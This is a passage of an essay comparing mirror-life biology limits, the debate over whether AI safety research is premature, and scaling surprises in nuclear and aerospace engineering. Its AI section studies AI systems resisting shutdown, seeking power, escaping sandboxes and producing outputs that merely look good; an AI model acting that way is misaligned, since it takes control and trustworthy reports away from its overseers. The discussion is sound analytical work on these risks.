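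Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist and the first name on the warning, says in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that she could list what needs to happen to create mirror life, and that none of it relies on breakthroughs that might never come. The warning put the capability at least a decade away. Two of its signatories later gave a range of 10 to 30 years in Think Global Health.

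Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, who makes mirror molecules, thinks a mirror cell is much further off. Zhu (2025) writes in *Nature* that his group needed nearly four years to make a mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, the longest anyone had reported. The group had been trying to build a simplified mirror ribosome since 2016 and was still years from success. Even that ribosome could make only small proteins, while a living cell needs hundreds to thousands of different components, some of which nobody has yet characterised.

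### The proposal not to build it

Some of those who signed the warning had wanted to build a mirror cell themselves. Adamala and Glass recall in *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that they began working towards one around 2018. Like Berg, they wanted to stop their own line of work, but they asked for much more than a pause. Adamala and colleagues proposed that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They also proposed that funders refuse to support attempts, and that nobody make a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. They suggested monitoring purchases of the building blocks of mirror DNA. They wanted research to continue on individual mirror molecules, which could make long-lasting drugs.

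Biologists rejected, for mirror bacteria, the kind of containment that the NIH had relied on in 1976. Engineers could make a mirror bacterium depend on a chemical not found in nature, as χ1776 did, but evolution or human error might defeat the safeguard. Once a weakened mirror bacterium existed, someone else could also fairly easily make a version without the weakness. High-grade laboratories could not guarantee containment either, because they too have accidents.

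The request had some effect. In February 2025 scientists met at Asilomar again, and nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement against creating mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. Two signatories wrote in Think Global Health that they knew of nobody still trying to build a mirror bacterium. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that Chinese and European projects in mirror biology have shrunk or ended.

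### Critics and official bodies

Zhu agrees that nobody should create organisms that endanger health or the environment. But he considers restrictions on basic research premature, because mirror life is remote and much about it is unknown. He also questions part of the argument that mirror bacteria would be dangerous. The sugar chains on a bacterium's surface are less uniform in their handedness than proteins or DNA, so a whole mirror bacterium might provoke a stronger immune response than its separate molecules do.

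The UK Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025), which summarises a discussion among twelve experts, adds that reversed molecules might hide a bacterium from the immune system but might also make it less able to cause disease, and nobody knows how these effects would balance. Some existing antibiotics would probably still work on an infected patient, though nobody could treat a whole ecosystem with them. The experts thought mirror organisms were at least decades away and opposed a ban on all mirror research. Two of them had signed the *Science* warning, so someone can oppose mirror bacteria without wanting to ban all mirror research.

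Scientists at a US workshop in September 2025 were divided. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records one participant's view that significant evidence for assessing the threat is lacking, and another's that it is too early to identify ways of reducing the risk. A third thought that a mirror ribosome might be a red line, because it could lead to a system that copies itself. Others expected large technical hurdles to remain even after one was built.

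Public bodies have mostly agreed with the warning. The WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) concludes that mirror life could plausibly cause catastrophic harm and offers few foreseeable benefits. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* called for international red lines well before anyone could build mirror life. The US government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists the creation of mirror organisms among the research that federal agencies may not fund. Banning privately funded work would take further legislation.

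The agreement among these bodies is weaker evidence than it looks, because the WHO and the UN board drew heavily on the same analysis and none of the bodies had new experiments on how a mirror bacterium would behave.

### Waiting for a checkpoint

Zhu proposes tightening the rules as knowledge grows, with a checkpoint when scientists first assemble a self-replicating natural cell from biological parts. A mirror cell would be much harder to make, so governments would still have time to act.

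*A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) argues that adaptive rules would give little protection, because reliable early warnings are few and the first mirror organism might already be beyond control. Zhu's checkpoint would be such a warning, but its value depends on how long it would then take to make a mirror cell. If chemists keep improving mirror components before the checkpoint is reached, the step from a natural synthetic cell to a mirror one could be shorter by that point than it looks today.

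Zhu also argues that banning molecular cloning long before it produced insulin would have been premature. Biologists halted some of that research in 1974, and human insulin from engineered bacteria still went on sale in 1982. This history supports his argument against a permanent ban, but it also suggests that a field can pause briefly without losing its benefits.

### Why the polyoma test has no mirror counterpart

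The biologists of 1974 had only a vague idea of how harm might occur, but they had good precursors to test. They could put a mouse virus into a crippled bacterium and see what happened to mice. Scientists who worry about mirror life have a much more specific idea of how it could cause harm, but the equivalent test would require making a mirror bacterium, which is what they want to prevent, and giving it to an animal.

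Biologists can still test parts of the argument. Participants at the National Academies workshop suggested exposing animals or lab-grown tissue to agreed mirror components and watching the immune response. Because the argument relies on a specific mechanism, biologists can tell which results would matter most. If mirror sugar chains provoked a strong immune response, for example, the case for widespread lethal infection would weaken. But no test of separate molecules can show how a living, growing cell would fare, and the Government Office for Science's experts doubted that anyone would understand many of the risks unless mirror life existed.

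| Feature | Recombinant DNA in 1974 | Mirror life in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Specified threat mechanism | Partial: testable steps for cancer viruses, mostly bare outcomes for other dangers | Partial: a full chain of steps, but nobody can check the later ones |
| Known governing laws | Absent | Partial: chemistry predicts the cell in isolation, but not its effect on hosts and ecosystems |
| Adversary | Absent: the concern was accidents | Partial: a malicious group might remove safeguards, but nobody is known to be trying |
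| Small controlling community | Present: every laboratory observed the moratorium | Partial: the few known groups have stopped, but others could eventually start |
| Study on precursors | Present | Partial: mirror molecules exist, but findings may not carry over to a whole cell |

A ban that no experiment can lift is easier to accept when people give up little by keeping it. Berg's committee was holding back a method with enormous uses throughout biology. Mirror bacteria might be used to produce mirror drugs, but chemists can make such molecules in other ways. It is harder to decide whether to ban the mirror ribosome as well. Zhu expects it to speed up drug discovery greatly, while some of the scientists the WHO cites want to prevent anyone from building it.

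## Is safety research premature when the governing laws are unknown?

Yann LeCun doubts that anyone can work out how to make a machine safe before someone has designed it. His objection to early work on controlling advanced AI goes further than Ting Zhu's objection to early limits on mirror-life research.

According to NDTV's *Meta Scientist Yann LeCun Dismisses AI Threat To Humanity*, LeCun also predicted that AI would become "incredibly reliable and safe", as turbojets, which nobody had invented in 1930, eventually did. He returned to the aviation comparison in May 2024, when a researcher leaving OpenAI called for work on controlling AI much smarter than people. Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research* reports LeCun's reply that someone first needed a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat. Decision Management Community's *Yann LeCun* quotes his comparison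 with someone in 1925 who urgently wants to control aircraft that carry hundreds of passengers across oceans at nearly the speed of sound.

LeCun made the argument most fully in an interview, TIME's *Yann LeCun*. He said that anyone can imagine hundreds of ways for a turbojet to blow up, but designing a reliable one takes expertise. Airliners became safe through decades of fine-tuning, he said, and nobody in 1960 would have built the first transatlantic jet and sent it across the ocean untested with a thousand people aboard. On this view, disasters imagined before a design exists are a poor guide to the real machine, and its builders will find the actual faults by testing it.

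TIME's editors added a note that this trial and error had killed thousands of passengers. Engineers could investigate each crash and improve the next aircraft, so the deaths don't refute LeCun. But his method works only if someone is still able to investigate after a failure.

### LeCun's position in 2026

LeCun has since left Meta to start AMI Labs, which is developing a different kind of AI. He has no doubt that machines will one day match people in every domain. He says in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) that this will take a few conceptual breakthroughs, and that people will still be the boss of AI systems that are better than them at research. He forecasts that within five years researchers might, at best, be convinced they are on a good path to human-level AI (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026).

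He does see a danger in current AI agents, because almost none of them can predict the results of their actions. His remedy is a world model, which takes the current state of the world and a possible action and predicts what would happen next. A system with a good one could check a plan before carrying it out.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 did not change LeCun's mind. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that such incidents are "totally preventable", and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments in which companies test agents. In Seoul that October, he said that AI development with proper safety standards would be safer than building jets, according to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He argued that a system able to dominate humanity can't suddenly appear, because AI improves gradually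 in many separate areas. He also said that current AI only reproduces existing human knowledge, except in mathematics and software. That is a large exception, because AI research consists mostly of mathematics and software.

LeCun also questions the motives of people who warn about AI, but their motives have no bearing on whether early safety research can succeed. NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* reports that in November he accused Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of exaggerating the dangers so that governments would outlaw models that anyone can download.

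LeCun has done some of this research himself. In the TIME interview, he proposed hard-wiring objectives into future AI so that, by construction, it can't produce an output that breaks its guardrails. He was describing a way to make a system safe before anyone had a good design for it. So he must think researchers can say some useful things about safety in advance, and he disagrees mainly about how much they can say and how urgent it is.

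### What engineers knew about turbojets in 1930

The year 1930 is a poor choice for LeCun's example because the turbojet had already been proposed by then. Frank Whittle, a British air force officer, applied for a patent on one that January, and the Frenchman Maxime Guillaume had patented a similar idea in 1921. Whittle's first engine ran in 1937, a German jet flew in 1939, and jet airliners began carrying paying passengers in 1952.

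Engineers also had a good deal of relevant theory and experience. A turbojet compresses air, burns fuel in it, and sends the hot gas through a turbine that drives the compressor. In 1926 A. A. Griffith, a British government engineer, published a theory of turbine and compressor blades that treated them as small wings. Builders of steam turbines had decades of experience with fast-spinning wheels.

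Take the danger that a turbine wheel flies apart. For a thin spinning ring,

stress = density × (rim speed)²

Steel has a density of about 7,850 kilograms per cubic metre. In a thin steel ring spinning at a rim speed of 300 metres per second, the stress is 7,850 × 300², or roughly 700 million pascals, while ordinary structural steel yields at about 250 million. Doubling the speed would quadruple the stress. A real turbine wheel is a shaped disc, so its stresses are harder to calculate, but anyone who read Whittle's patent could have seen that the wheel would need unusually strong metal.

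Other failures were harder to foresee.

| Later failure in jet engines | What engineers knew by 1930 | Could they have foreseen it? |
|---|---|---|
| The turbine wheel bursts | How stress rises with speed | Yes |
| Hot blades slowly stretch | Metals under load creep, especially when hot | Yes, but not how long a new alloy would last |
| Blades vibrate until they crack | Wilfred Campbell's 1924 work on vibrating steam-turbine wheels | Yes, but not the dangerous speeds of a particular engine |
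| A tiny flaw in a titanium disc grows into a crack (Sioux City, 1989) | Griffith's 1921 theory of how cracks spread | Only in general, because nobody yet built engines from titanium |
| Volcanic ash melts inside the engines and stops all four (near Java, 1982) | Nothing that pointed to this danger | Probably not |

So an engineer in 1930 could have named several of the main dangers and said what to measure, but couldn't have produced a safe engine. LeCun is right that reliability took decades of testing, but his turbojet example doesn't show that early work would have been useless. It also isn't a case of unknown governing laws, because mechanics and thermodynamics already covered much of what a turbojet does. The turbojet would therefore rate "partial" on that feature. Advanced AI rates "absent" because no established theory predicts what aims a trained network will have or how it will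 act on them.

### How the Wright brothers managed without a theory

The invention of the aeroplane is a closer match, because the Wright brothers had no adequate theory of flight and some of the published data misled them. They also knew that flying was dangerous, since Otto Lilienthal, a German pioneer whose work they followed, had broken his neck in a glider crash in 1896.

The Wright brothers decided to solve control before power. Wilbur reasoned that if a pilot could control the machine, a failed motor would mean only a slow descent. They spent years on gliders before they added an engine, while rivals who put power first, such as Samuel Langley, failed. They often flew a glider like a kite, with nobody on board. When they went up themselves, they stayed low over soft sand.

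The Wright brothers' 1901 glider produced far less lift than they had calculated. One reason was a standard coefficient for air pressure, which engineers took to be 0.005 when the true value was about 0.0033. This error alone would give a wing a third less lift than expected. They stopped trusting the published tables, built a small wind tunnel and measured about 200 model wings. Their next glider flew well, and they made their first powered flights in December 1903.

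This history supports LeCun in one respect. The Wrights learned by building and testing, and they couldn't make flying safe in advance. In 1908 Orville crashed during a demonstration, killing his passenger, Thomas Selfridge. But the brothers did most of their work on control before they built a powered aeroplane. This was possible because kites, gliders and model wings obey the same aerodynamics as the full machine, and because a crash would kill one or two people at most.

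### Machines that do exactly what people ask

Some early replies to LeCun concerned the danger itself more than its timing. In 2016 he wrote that a robot takeover would require many stupid engineering mistakes at once, like building a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine and no brakes, and that any risk was decades away. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, answered that people who worried about AI mostly agreed with that timing. He added that they feared a capable system whose objective leaves something out, and that he knew of nobody who feared malevolent AI.

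Muehlhauser quoted Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who explained that if an objective depends on only some of the things a system can change, the system will often push the rest to extremes. Suppose a program divides 100 hectares between crops and woodland, and its objective counts only the harvest. The best plan by that measure is 100 hectares of crops and no woodland, even if the owner values the woodland.

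Ten years later LeCun blamed leaky sandboxes for the Hugging Face attack and said, "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do". Russell makes the same complaint in almost the same words, but he sees a flaw in how people give machines their objectives, while LeCun sees ordinary bad engineering.

Russell and LeCun argued the point on Facebook in 2019. Russell illustrated the argument that machines would resist shutdown with a toy example, in which a robot rewarded only for fetching coffee does best to disable anyone who might switch it off. LeCun replied that nobody clever enough to build such a machine would be stupid enough to leave out safeguards, and that designers could correct an objective when it caused trouble. He cited Facebook, which had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell used click-maximising systems as evidence for his own side, since companies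 had built them with a bad objective in the first place.

Russell didn't think anyone could write down the right objective in advance, so he wanted machines that are uncertain about what people want. *The Off-Switch Game*, a 2016 paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, shows why this might help. Suppose a robot is considering an action that is equally likely, as far as it knows, to be worth +10 or −6 to its owner, and the owner knows which value is correct.

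- If it acts at once, the average result is +2.
- If it switches itself off, the result is 0.
- If it waits and lets the owner decide, the owner allows the good action and blocks the bad one, for an average of +5.

So the robot does best by leaving the off switch working. The result holds for any design that reasons this way, but it depends on the owner's judgement. If the owner makes the wrong choice 40% of the time, waiting is worth only 1.8 on average, so the robot does better by acting without permission. It also has no reason to wait if it is already certain what the owner wants.

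### Aiming at the Moon

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks missing theory is a reason to start safety research early. In *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, a dialogue he published in 2018, people are building ever more powerful rockets, but nobody has discovered calculus or the laws of motion. One character assumes that a pilot can point the rocket at the Moon and correct its course on the way. The other is trying to work out how to fire a cannonball so fast that it circles the Earth forever. Nobody wants such a cannonball, but until people understand its path, they can't understand a voyage to the Moon. Yudkowsky sees research on idealised AI similarly, as an attempt to become less confused about what it would mean to aim a powerful system at a goal.

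In the real world, this theory did come first. Isaac Newton described the orbiting cannonball in the 1680s, about 270 years before the first artificial satellite, and his laws still held when engineers needed them. But Newton could check his ideas against the Moon and planets, whose movements astronomers had recorded for centuries. AI researchers have no such record of minds more capable than people.

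Rockets also exploded even though engineers knew Newton's laws. *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment* (adamShimi, 2022) describes how often parts failed during the Apollo programme. Engines shook violently or blew up, and metal sheets warped in simulated space temperatures. Engineers made the rocket reliable by repeatedly testing and redesigning it, but they also needed a theory to aim it at the Moon. Yudkowsky thinks the central problem in AI safety is like aiming the rocket, while LeCun thinks it is like making the rocket reliable. If LeCun is right, most safety work does have to wait until the AI is built.

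### Learning about a system that doesn't exist

adamShimi's essay asks which habits of ordinary science and engineering would fail for AI powerful enough to reshape the world. Researchers can't experiment on such a system, because it doesn't exist. This is a common reason for putting the work off until it does. But waiting helps only if people can try again after a failure, and with a powerful enough system the first failure might be the last. So researchers must either solve the problem beforehand or find a way to experiment safely.

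Engineers also usually know the limits of what they are designing for. A bridge has a maximum load, and a cryptographer assumes that an attacker has limited computing power. Nobody knows a useful limit on what a future AI system could work out or do. Researchers also can't safely study such a system in isolation, because it might exploit something they left out of their model. For example, attackers have broken otherwise secure codes by measuring how much power a computer chip uses.

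Other fields have found ways around some of these difficulties. As adamShimi points out, geologists and evolutionary biologists study events they can't repeat. Theoretical computer scientists prove that a method works however long messages between computers take to arrive. Such a proof holds for every network that meets its assumptions, including networks nobody has built.

Alex Turner and colleagues used this approach in 2021 to study whether capable agents would seek power. In the simplest version, an agent can accept a shutdown, which leads to one final outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. There are 24 ways to assign any four different rewards to these outcomes, one to each. In 6 of them, shutdown gets the highest reward, so the agent does best to accept it. In the other 18, it does best to stay on.

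With *n* outcomes available to an agent that stays on,

share of arrangements that favour staying on = *n* ÷ (*n* + 1)

The share is 75% for three outcomes and 99% for ninety-nine. The general theorem is weaker. In environments with certain symmetries, for any set of rewards, at least half of the rearrangements of those rewards make it best to keep more options open. This result doesn't depend on how the agent is built.

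The theorem assumes that the agent chooses perfectly and cares only about its rewards. It also counts every arrangement of the rewards equally, but developers don't assign rewards at random. They could give shutdown the highest reward, but the agent would then switch itself off at once and do no work, so they need something subtler. The result shows only that building an agent willing to accept a shutdown takes deliberate design. It gives no probability that a real system will resist one.

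The theorem also doesn't show that training produces agents of this kind. A network that earned high rewards in training may not pursue reward afterwards, and Turner himself later warned against using the theorem to predict what trained systems will do. In 2022 he and Prasad Tadepalli extended the result to many agents that don't choose perfectly, removing one of its assumptions. Researchers still have to test whether actual models fit the remaining assumptions.

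### Three meanings of "premature"

People who call safety research premature may mean that it can't produce results, that its results won't apply to the machine that people eventually build, or that the same effort would achieve more later. Different evidence bears on each claim.

Research can produce results before the technology it concerns exists. Griffith had a theory of turbine blades eleven years before Whittle's engine ran, and Turner and colleagues proved a theorem about agents that nobody has built. These results depend on assumptions, as most engineering theory does.

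Whether a result applies to the final design depends on what it assumes. The formula for a spinning ring assumes almost nothing about the engine, so it also works for turbojets. In 1923, Edgar Buckingham of the US Bureau of Standards found that jet propulsion would burn about four times as much fuel as a propeller at 250 miles an hour. His finding applied poorly to later jets because he assumed a compressor driven by a piston engine and a speed that aircraft soon far exceeded.

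AI safety research has a mixed record of applying to later systems. MIRI's early mathematics concerned idealised reasoners and has had little visible influence on how companies train neural networks. But in 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking people about 900 times which of two short clips looked better. Within about five years, companies were using the same basic method to train chatbots. The researchers didn't need to know what a chatbot would look like, because the method requires only a system that learns from rewards and a person who can compare its outputs. A weakness of the method carried over too, since people can reward an output that merely looks good.

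It is harder to judge whether researchers should wait. Toby Ord considered the timing of such work in a 2014 essay. People who work later know more about the danger and waste less effort on the wrong problem. But early work can change a field's direction while that is still easy, and it can train the researchers who will be needed later. Some research also has to be done in order, so hiring more people at the end can't make up for a late start.

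Waiting for a recognisable design before starting safety work is reasonable only if the work takes less time than the gap between the design's arrival and its first dangerous use. For turbojets, 22 years passed between Whittle's patent and the first airline passengers. LeCun expects a long gap for AI too, because he thinks the right design is still missing and progress will be gradual. Christiano thinks a takeover could happen within three years, using descendants of today's models. If he might be right, researchers can't wait for the final design before starting on a safety problem that takes ten years to solve. But if LeCun is right, researchers who start now may spend years studying the wrong kind of machine.

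Starting safety research too early wastes some researchers' time, which is less serious than starting too late, a mistake that could be irreversible. This favours doing some work now, but it doesn't justify every project, and it is a weaker argument for precautions that would make people give up large benefits.

### Work that doesn't depend on the final design

Early work is most likely to stay useful if it relies on few details of the machine. General results such as the off-switch calculation qualify, as long as researchers check their assumptions against real systems. Measuring tools also qualify. The Wrights could use their wind tunnel to test wings they designed later, and similarly, a good method for detecting when a model cheats could be tried on future models.

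Some precautions also work without understanding what goes on inside the machine. Soft sand protected the Wrights whatever made a glider fall, and the containment rules that followed Asilomar reduced the chance of an escape even though biologists couldn't say what an escaped organism would do. A secure sandbox is the obvious equivalent for AI. LeCun's own diagnosis of the Hugging Face attack implies that companies should have built better sandboxes before they tested the agents, which didn't require a theory of intelligence. But a sandbox that holds one model may not hold a more capable one, so companies would have to keep testing and strengthening it.

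## Did safety findings survive scale-up in nuclear and aerospace engineering?

Engineers used results from small reactors, aircraft and bombs to predict how larger ones would behave. Some of those results carried over almost exactly. Others didn't, and the larger version broke, stopped or exploded with about twice the expected force.

### When a small model predicts a large machine

A model is a reliable guide if the same physical effects dominate at both sizes and in the same balance. Engineers check the balance by comparing ratios. For air flowing over a wing, the most important ratio is usually the Reynolds number. Osborne Reynolds showed in 1883 that this ratio largely determines when smooth flow in a pipe becomes turbulent.

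Reynolds number = (density × speed × length) ÷ viscosity

Air flows in the same pattern around two wings with the same shape and Reynolds number, as long as both move well below the speed of sound. A wing that measures 2 metres from front to back and moves at 60 metres per second through air near sea level has a Reynolds number of about 8 million. A quarter-size model at the same airspeed has a Reynolds number of about 2 million, so it may stall at a different angle.

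Compressing the air can restore the match, because four times the pressure gives four times the density and hardly changes the viscosity. Blowing the air four times as fast would also restore it, but 240 metres per second is about 70% of the speed of sound, and air behaves differently at such speeds. In the 1920s American engineers built a wind tunnel that ran at about 20 times atmospheric pressure, so that a one-twentieth-scale model could match the full-size aircraft's Reynolds number.

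Engineers also need the square-cube law, which Galileo explained in 1638, because a matching Reynolds number doesn't show whether the wing is strong enough. If a structure becomes four times as large in every dimension, its weight grows by a factor of 64 (4 × 4 × 4), but the area that bears the weight grows by a factor of only 16 (4 × 4). A 10-kilogram model on legs with a total cross-section of 1 square centimetre would become a 640-kilogram structure on 16 square centimetres, so each square centimetre would carry 40 kilograms instead of 10.

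By the same arithmetic, a larger object has less surface relative to its volume, so it loses a smaller share of whatever escapes through the surface. This let physicists plan the first nuclear reactor using piles that were too small to sustain a chain reaction.

### How Fermi's group predicted the first reactor

In a chain reaction, a uranium nucleus splits and releases neutrons that split other nuclei. The reproduction factor, *k*, is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. A pile is critical when *k* is exactly 1. In a small pile of uranium and graphite, so many neutrons escape that *k* stays below 1 however good the materials are.

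Enrico Fermi's group in Chicago built a series of these subcritical piles. They put a neutron source near the bottom of each pile and measured how quickly the neutrons thinned out towards the top. From this they calculated what *k* would be in an infinitely large pile of the same materials, from which no neutrons could escape. Fermi (1952), in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, gives 1.067 for uranium metal in graphite and 1.039 for the main arrangement with uranium oxide. By July 1942 the group had enough measurements to choose a design for a full-size test pile, according to Atomic Archive's *The Cubical Lattice Concept*.

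The group built that pile in layers on a squash court, and each night they left indium foil near the centre to measure the neutrons. The readings would rise without limit as the pile approached criticality, which made them hard to extrapolate. So the physicists divided the square of the pile's effective radius by the reading, which gave a number that would fall to zero at the critical size.

| Layers built | Neutron reading (counts per minute) | Radius squared ÷ reading |
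|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 29 | 221 | 229 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |

A straight line through the last two points reaches zero just before layer 56. The group stopped at layer 57, and the pile was critical. A line through the first two points reaches zero at about layer 49, so a crude early estimate would have made the builders careful too soon.

Tests on the subcritical piles had been slightly misleading, though. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account, reports that the new pile became critical at only three-quarters of the height predicted by the most cautious estimate. Fermi calculated that the earlier tests had understated *k* by 0.003 or 0.004. With all its neutron absorbers removed, the finished pile had a *k* of about 1.0006, so the error was at least five times the excess over 1 that drove the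 reaction. Measuring during construction therefore mattered more than the original forecast. As the pile neared the critical size, the builders also kept strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, inside it. Any one strip could stop the reaction.

Delayed neutrons made the pile easy to control. About 0.65% of the neutrons came from the fragments of split nuclei, mostly seconds after fission. Without them *k* would have been about 0.994 instead of 1.0006, so the reaction could grow only as fast as they arrived. The power doubled about once a minute, and when one of the control strips was a centimetre from its balance point, the change took hours. If every neutron had appeared at once, with roughly a thousandth of a second between generations, the power would have doubled about every 1.2 seconds.

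On 2 December 1942 Fermi had the last control rod withdrawn from the pile in steps. At each step he predicted where the neutron count would level off, and Atomic Archive's *Assembly for the Test* reports that he was right every time. He let the power reach only half a watt that day. Fermi had persuaded Arthur Compton that a runaway reaction was impossible, according to OSTI, an information office of the US Department of Energy. The government's official historians still called the experiment a gamble, because the pile had no radiation shield and stood in a crowded city.

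A good prediction can also come from mistakes that cancel. Chadwick (2021) writes in *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project & Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* that the first estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed were close to the final ones by "a lucky coincidence of canceling errors". Many of the underlying measurements were initially uncertain by more than 25%. Fermi's group had better grounds for confidence because they could compare each new layer with the forecast.

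### Langley's quarter-size aircraft

Samuel Langley, who led the Smithsonian Institution, flew an unmanned, petrol-powered aircraft in 1901 and again in August 1903, a quarter-size version of one meant to carry a person. That October a catapult launched the full-size aircraft from a houseboat, with the engineer Charles Manly on board, and it dropped straight into the Potomac River. On the second attempt, in December, the rear wings and tail collapsed during the launch. Manly survived both crashes.

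Langley's model weighed about 26 kilograms. A straight enlargement would have weighed 64 times as much, nearly 1,700 kilograms, far too heavy for the engine. Langley's team kept the real aircraft to about 340 kilograms with its pilot, or 13 times the weight of the model, on 16 times the wing area. Each square metre of wing therefore carried no more weight than on the model.

But the team had saved the weight by using slender parts, which didn't make the frame strong enough. A part's weight is proportional to its length times its cross-section. If the parts are four times as long and 13 times as heavy, their cross-section is only about 3.25 times as large. They carry 13 times the weight, so the stress is still four times as high. This calculation is rough, because it treats the engine and pilot as part of the frame, but it shows why the square-cube law is hard to escape without a new design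 or stronger materials.

Langley blamed the launching gear, which may have played a part. In 1914 the aviator Glenn Curtiss made short flights in the rebuilt aircraft, after changing its wings and their bracing. The Smithsonian used these flights to argue that Langley's machine could have flown in 1903, but withdrew the claim in 1942. Whatever the launcher's role, the model's flights couldn't show that the full-size wings would hold. The Wright brothers avoided this problem because their gliders were already large enough to carry a pilot.

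### The poison that appeared only at high power

Galileo could have warned Langley about stress. No scaling law warned the engineers at Hanford, in Washington State, about xenon.

Hanford's B Reactor made plutonium for the atomic bomb. *Piles of piles* (2020) gives its design power as 250 megawatts, nearly a hundred times that of the previous record-holder, the X-10 reactor at Oak Ridge. Operators started it on 26 September 1944. It ran smoothly at first, but then its power began to fall. They pulled the control rods out to compensate, but by the next evening all the rods were out and the reactor had shut down.

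Crawford Greenewalt, an engineer at DuPont, which built the reactor, plotted the decline and recognised the pattern of radioactive decay. The physicist John Wheeler worked out the cause. Splitting uranium produces iodine-135, half of which decays into xenon-135 in under seven hours. Xenon-135 absorbs slow neutrons thousands of times as readily as uranium-235 does. It also decays, with a half-life of about nine hours, so the reactor started up again after a shutdown, but new xenon would then have stopped it again.

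Xenon comes from fission, so a weak reactor makes very little of it. Fermi's first pile never ran above about 200 watts, less than a millionth of Hanford's design power. The X-10 reactor was powerful enough for hints of xenon's effect to appear. In Atomic Heritage Foundation's *The Control Room*, the physicist Leona Woods Marshall recalls that X-10 had behaved abnormally in ways that could have meant a poison, but nobody could prove it.

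Fermi thought 1,500 tubes of uranium would be enough for the B Reactor, but DuPont built 2,004. Some scientists complained that the company was being too cautious, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Loading the extra tubes with uranium let the reactor produce enough neutrons to make up for those absorbed by xenon, and it reached full power in February 1945.

Participants gave different reasons for the spare tubes. The Atomic Heritage Foundation credits George Graves, a DuPont engineer who didn't trust the physicists to have thought of everything. *John Archibald Wheeler* (2019), a biographical memoir, records that Wheeler had urged a conservative design in case fission created an unknown nucleus that absorbed neutrons. He foresaw this kind of danger, but not which substance would cause it or how strongly it would absorb neutrons. The spare tubes worked regardless of why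 they were added, because they could make up for neutrons lost to almost any cause.

The surprise also happened to be safe, because it stopped the reaction. But as xenon built up at Chernobyl in 1986, operators withdrew most of the control rods to keep the reactor running, which helped cause the explosion.

### Two wrong forecasts at Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a thermonuclear device called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll. Its designers had predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, but the actual yield was 15 megatons.

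The usual explanation concerns the two kinds of lithium in the fuel. Neutrons turn lithium-6 into tritium, which fuses easily, and the designers supposedly assumed that lithium-7 would do nothing. *The Black Hole Case* uses this story to ask whether the safety argument for the Large Hadron Collider could contain a similar mistake. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) uses it as an example of outstanding scientists failing to anticipate a deadly possibility in nature.

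But lithium-7 probably doesn't explain Bravo's unexpectedly high yield. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, agree that the designers knew little about lithium-7. Between March and July 1954, the estimated cross section for making tritium from it rose more than sixfold. Yet when Los Alamos simulated Bravo with modern codes, lithium-7 contributed little to the yield, and codes at the Livermore laboratory gave similar results. Bates and Chadwick suspect another flaw in the original calculations, perhaps in how they treated materials under extreme pressure, and think the cause may never be known. Outsiders can't run these weapon codes, but agreement between two laboratories is better evidence than an untested explanation.

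The yield was not a complete surprise either. *Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013) reports from official records that the designers sent the task force an upper limit of about 15 megatons less than two weeks before the test. The task force used the maximum yield to decide how far away its own people should be, and the most probable yield to protect equipment. LA-602, the report on atmospheric ignition, had needed only an upper limit. The planners at Bikini had one too, and it may have saved lives among the test staff.

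The forecast of radioactive fallout did far more harm. One of its precursors was a 1.1-kiloton explosion in the Nevada desert in 1951. Analysts enlarged the Nevada fallout pattern using the cube root of the yield. For a 15-megaton bomb, the distances grow by

∛(15,000 ÷ 1.1) ≈ 24

On this basis the inhabited islands looked safe, even when analysts repeated the exercise afterwards with Bravo's true yield.

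The 10-megaton Mike test in 1952, a much larger precursor, had been misleading in a different way. Investigators could account for only about 5% of its radioactive debris, and many concluded that a very large explosion carries most of its debris into the stratosphere, where it stays until it is too weak and scattered to do much harm. The planners didn't fully rely on this conclusion, but they assumed that particles would fall at about 5,000 feet an hour. At that rate, debris from the base of the stratosphere, at 60,000 feet, would take twelve hours to land.

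Bravo's cloud rose to more than 115,000 feet and spread to a width of about 100 miles, whereas the forecast had assumed a column 15 miles wide. Large particles of coral fell from the top of the cloud much faster than expected, and within five hours dangerous fallout had reached the northern islands of Rongelap Atoll, about 110 miles away. By Kunkle and Ristvet's count, about 665 islanders received too much radiation. Fallout also hit a Japanese fishing boat, whose radio operator died that September.

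Kunkle and Ristvet argue that the islands would have been contaminated even if Bravo had produced the yield its designers expected. Their best evidence is a later 7-megaton test whose cloud also reached the stratosphere and was 45 miles wide after ten minutes. They worked for Los Alamos and the US Defense Department, which had an interest in showing that the planners had been careful. But they blame the planners' model of the cloud and reject the more convenient official explanation that the wind had changed.

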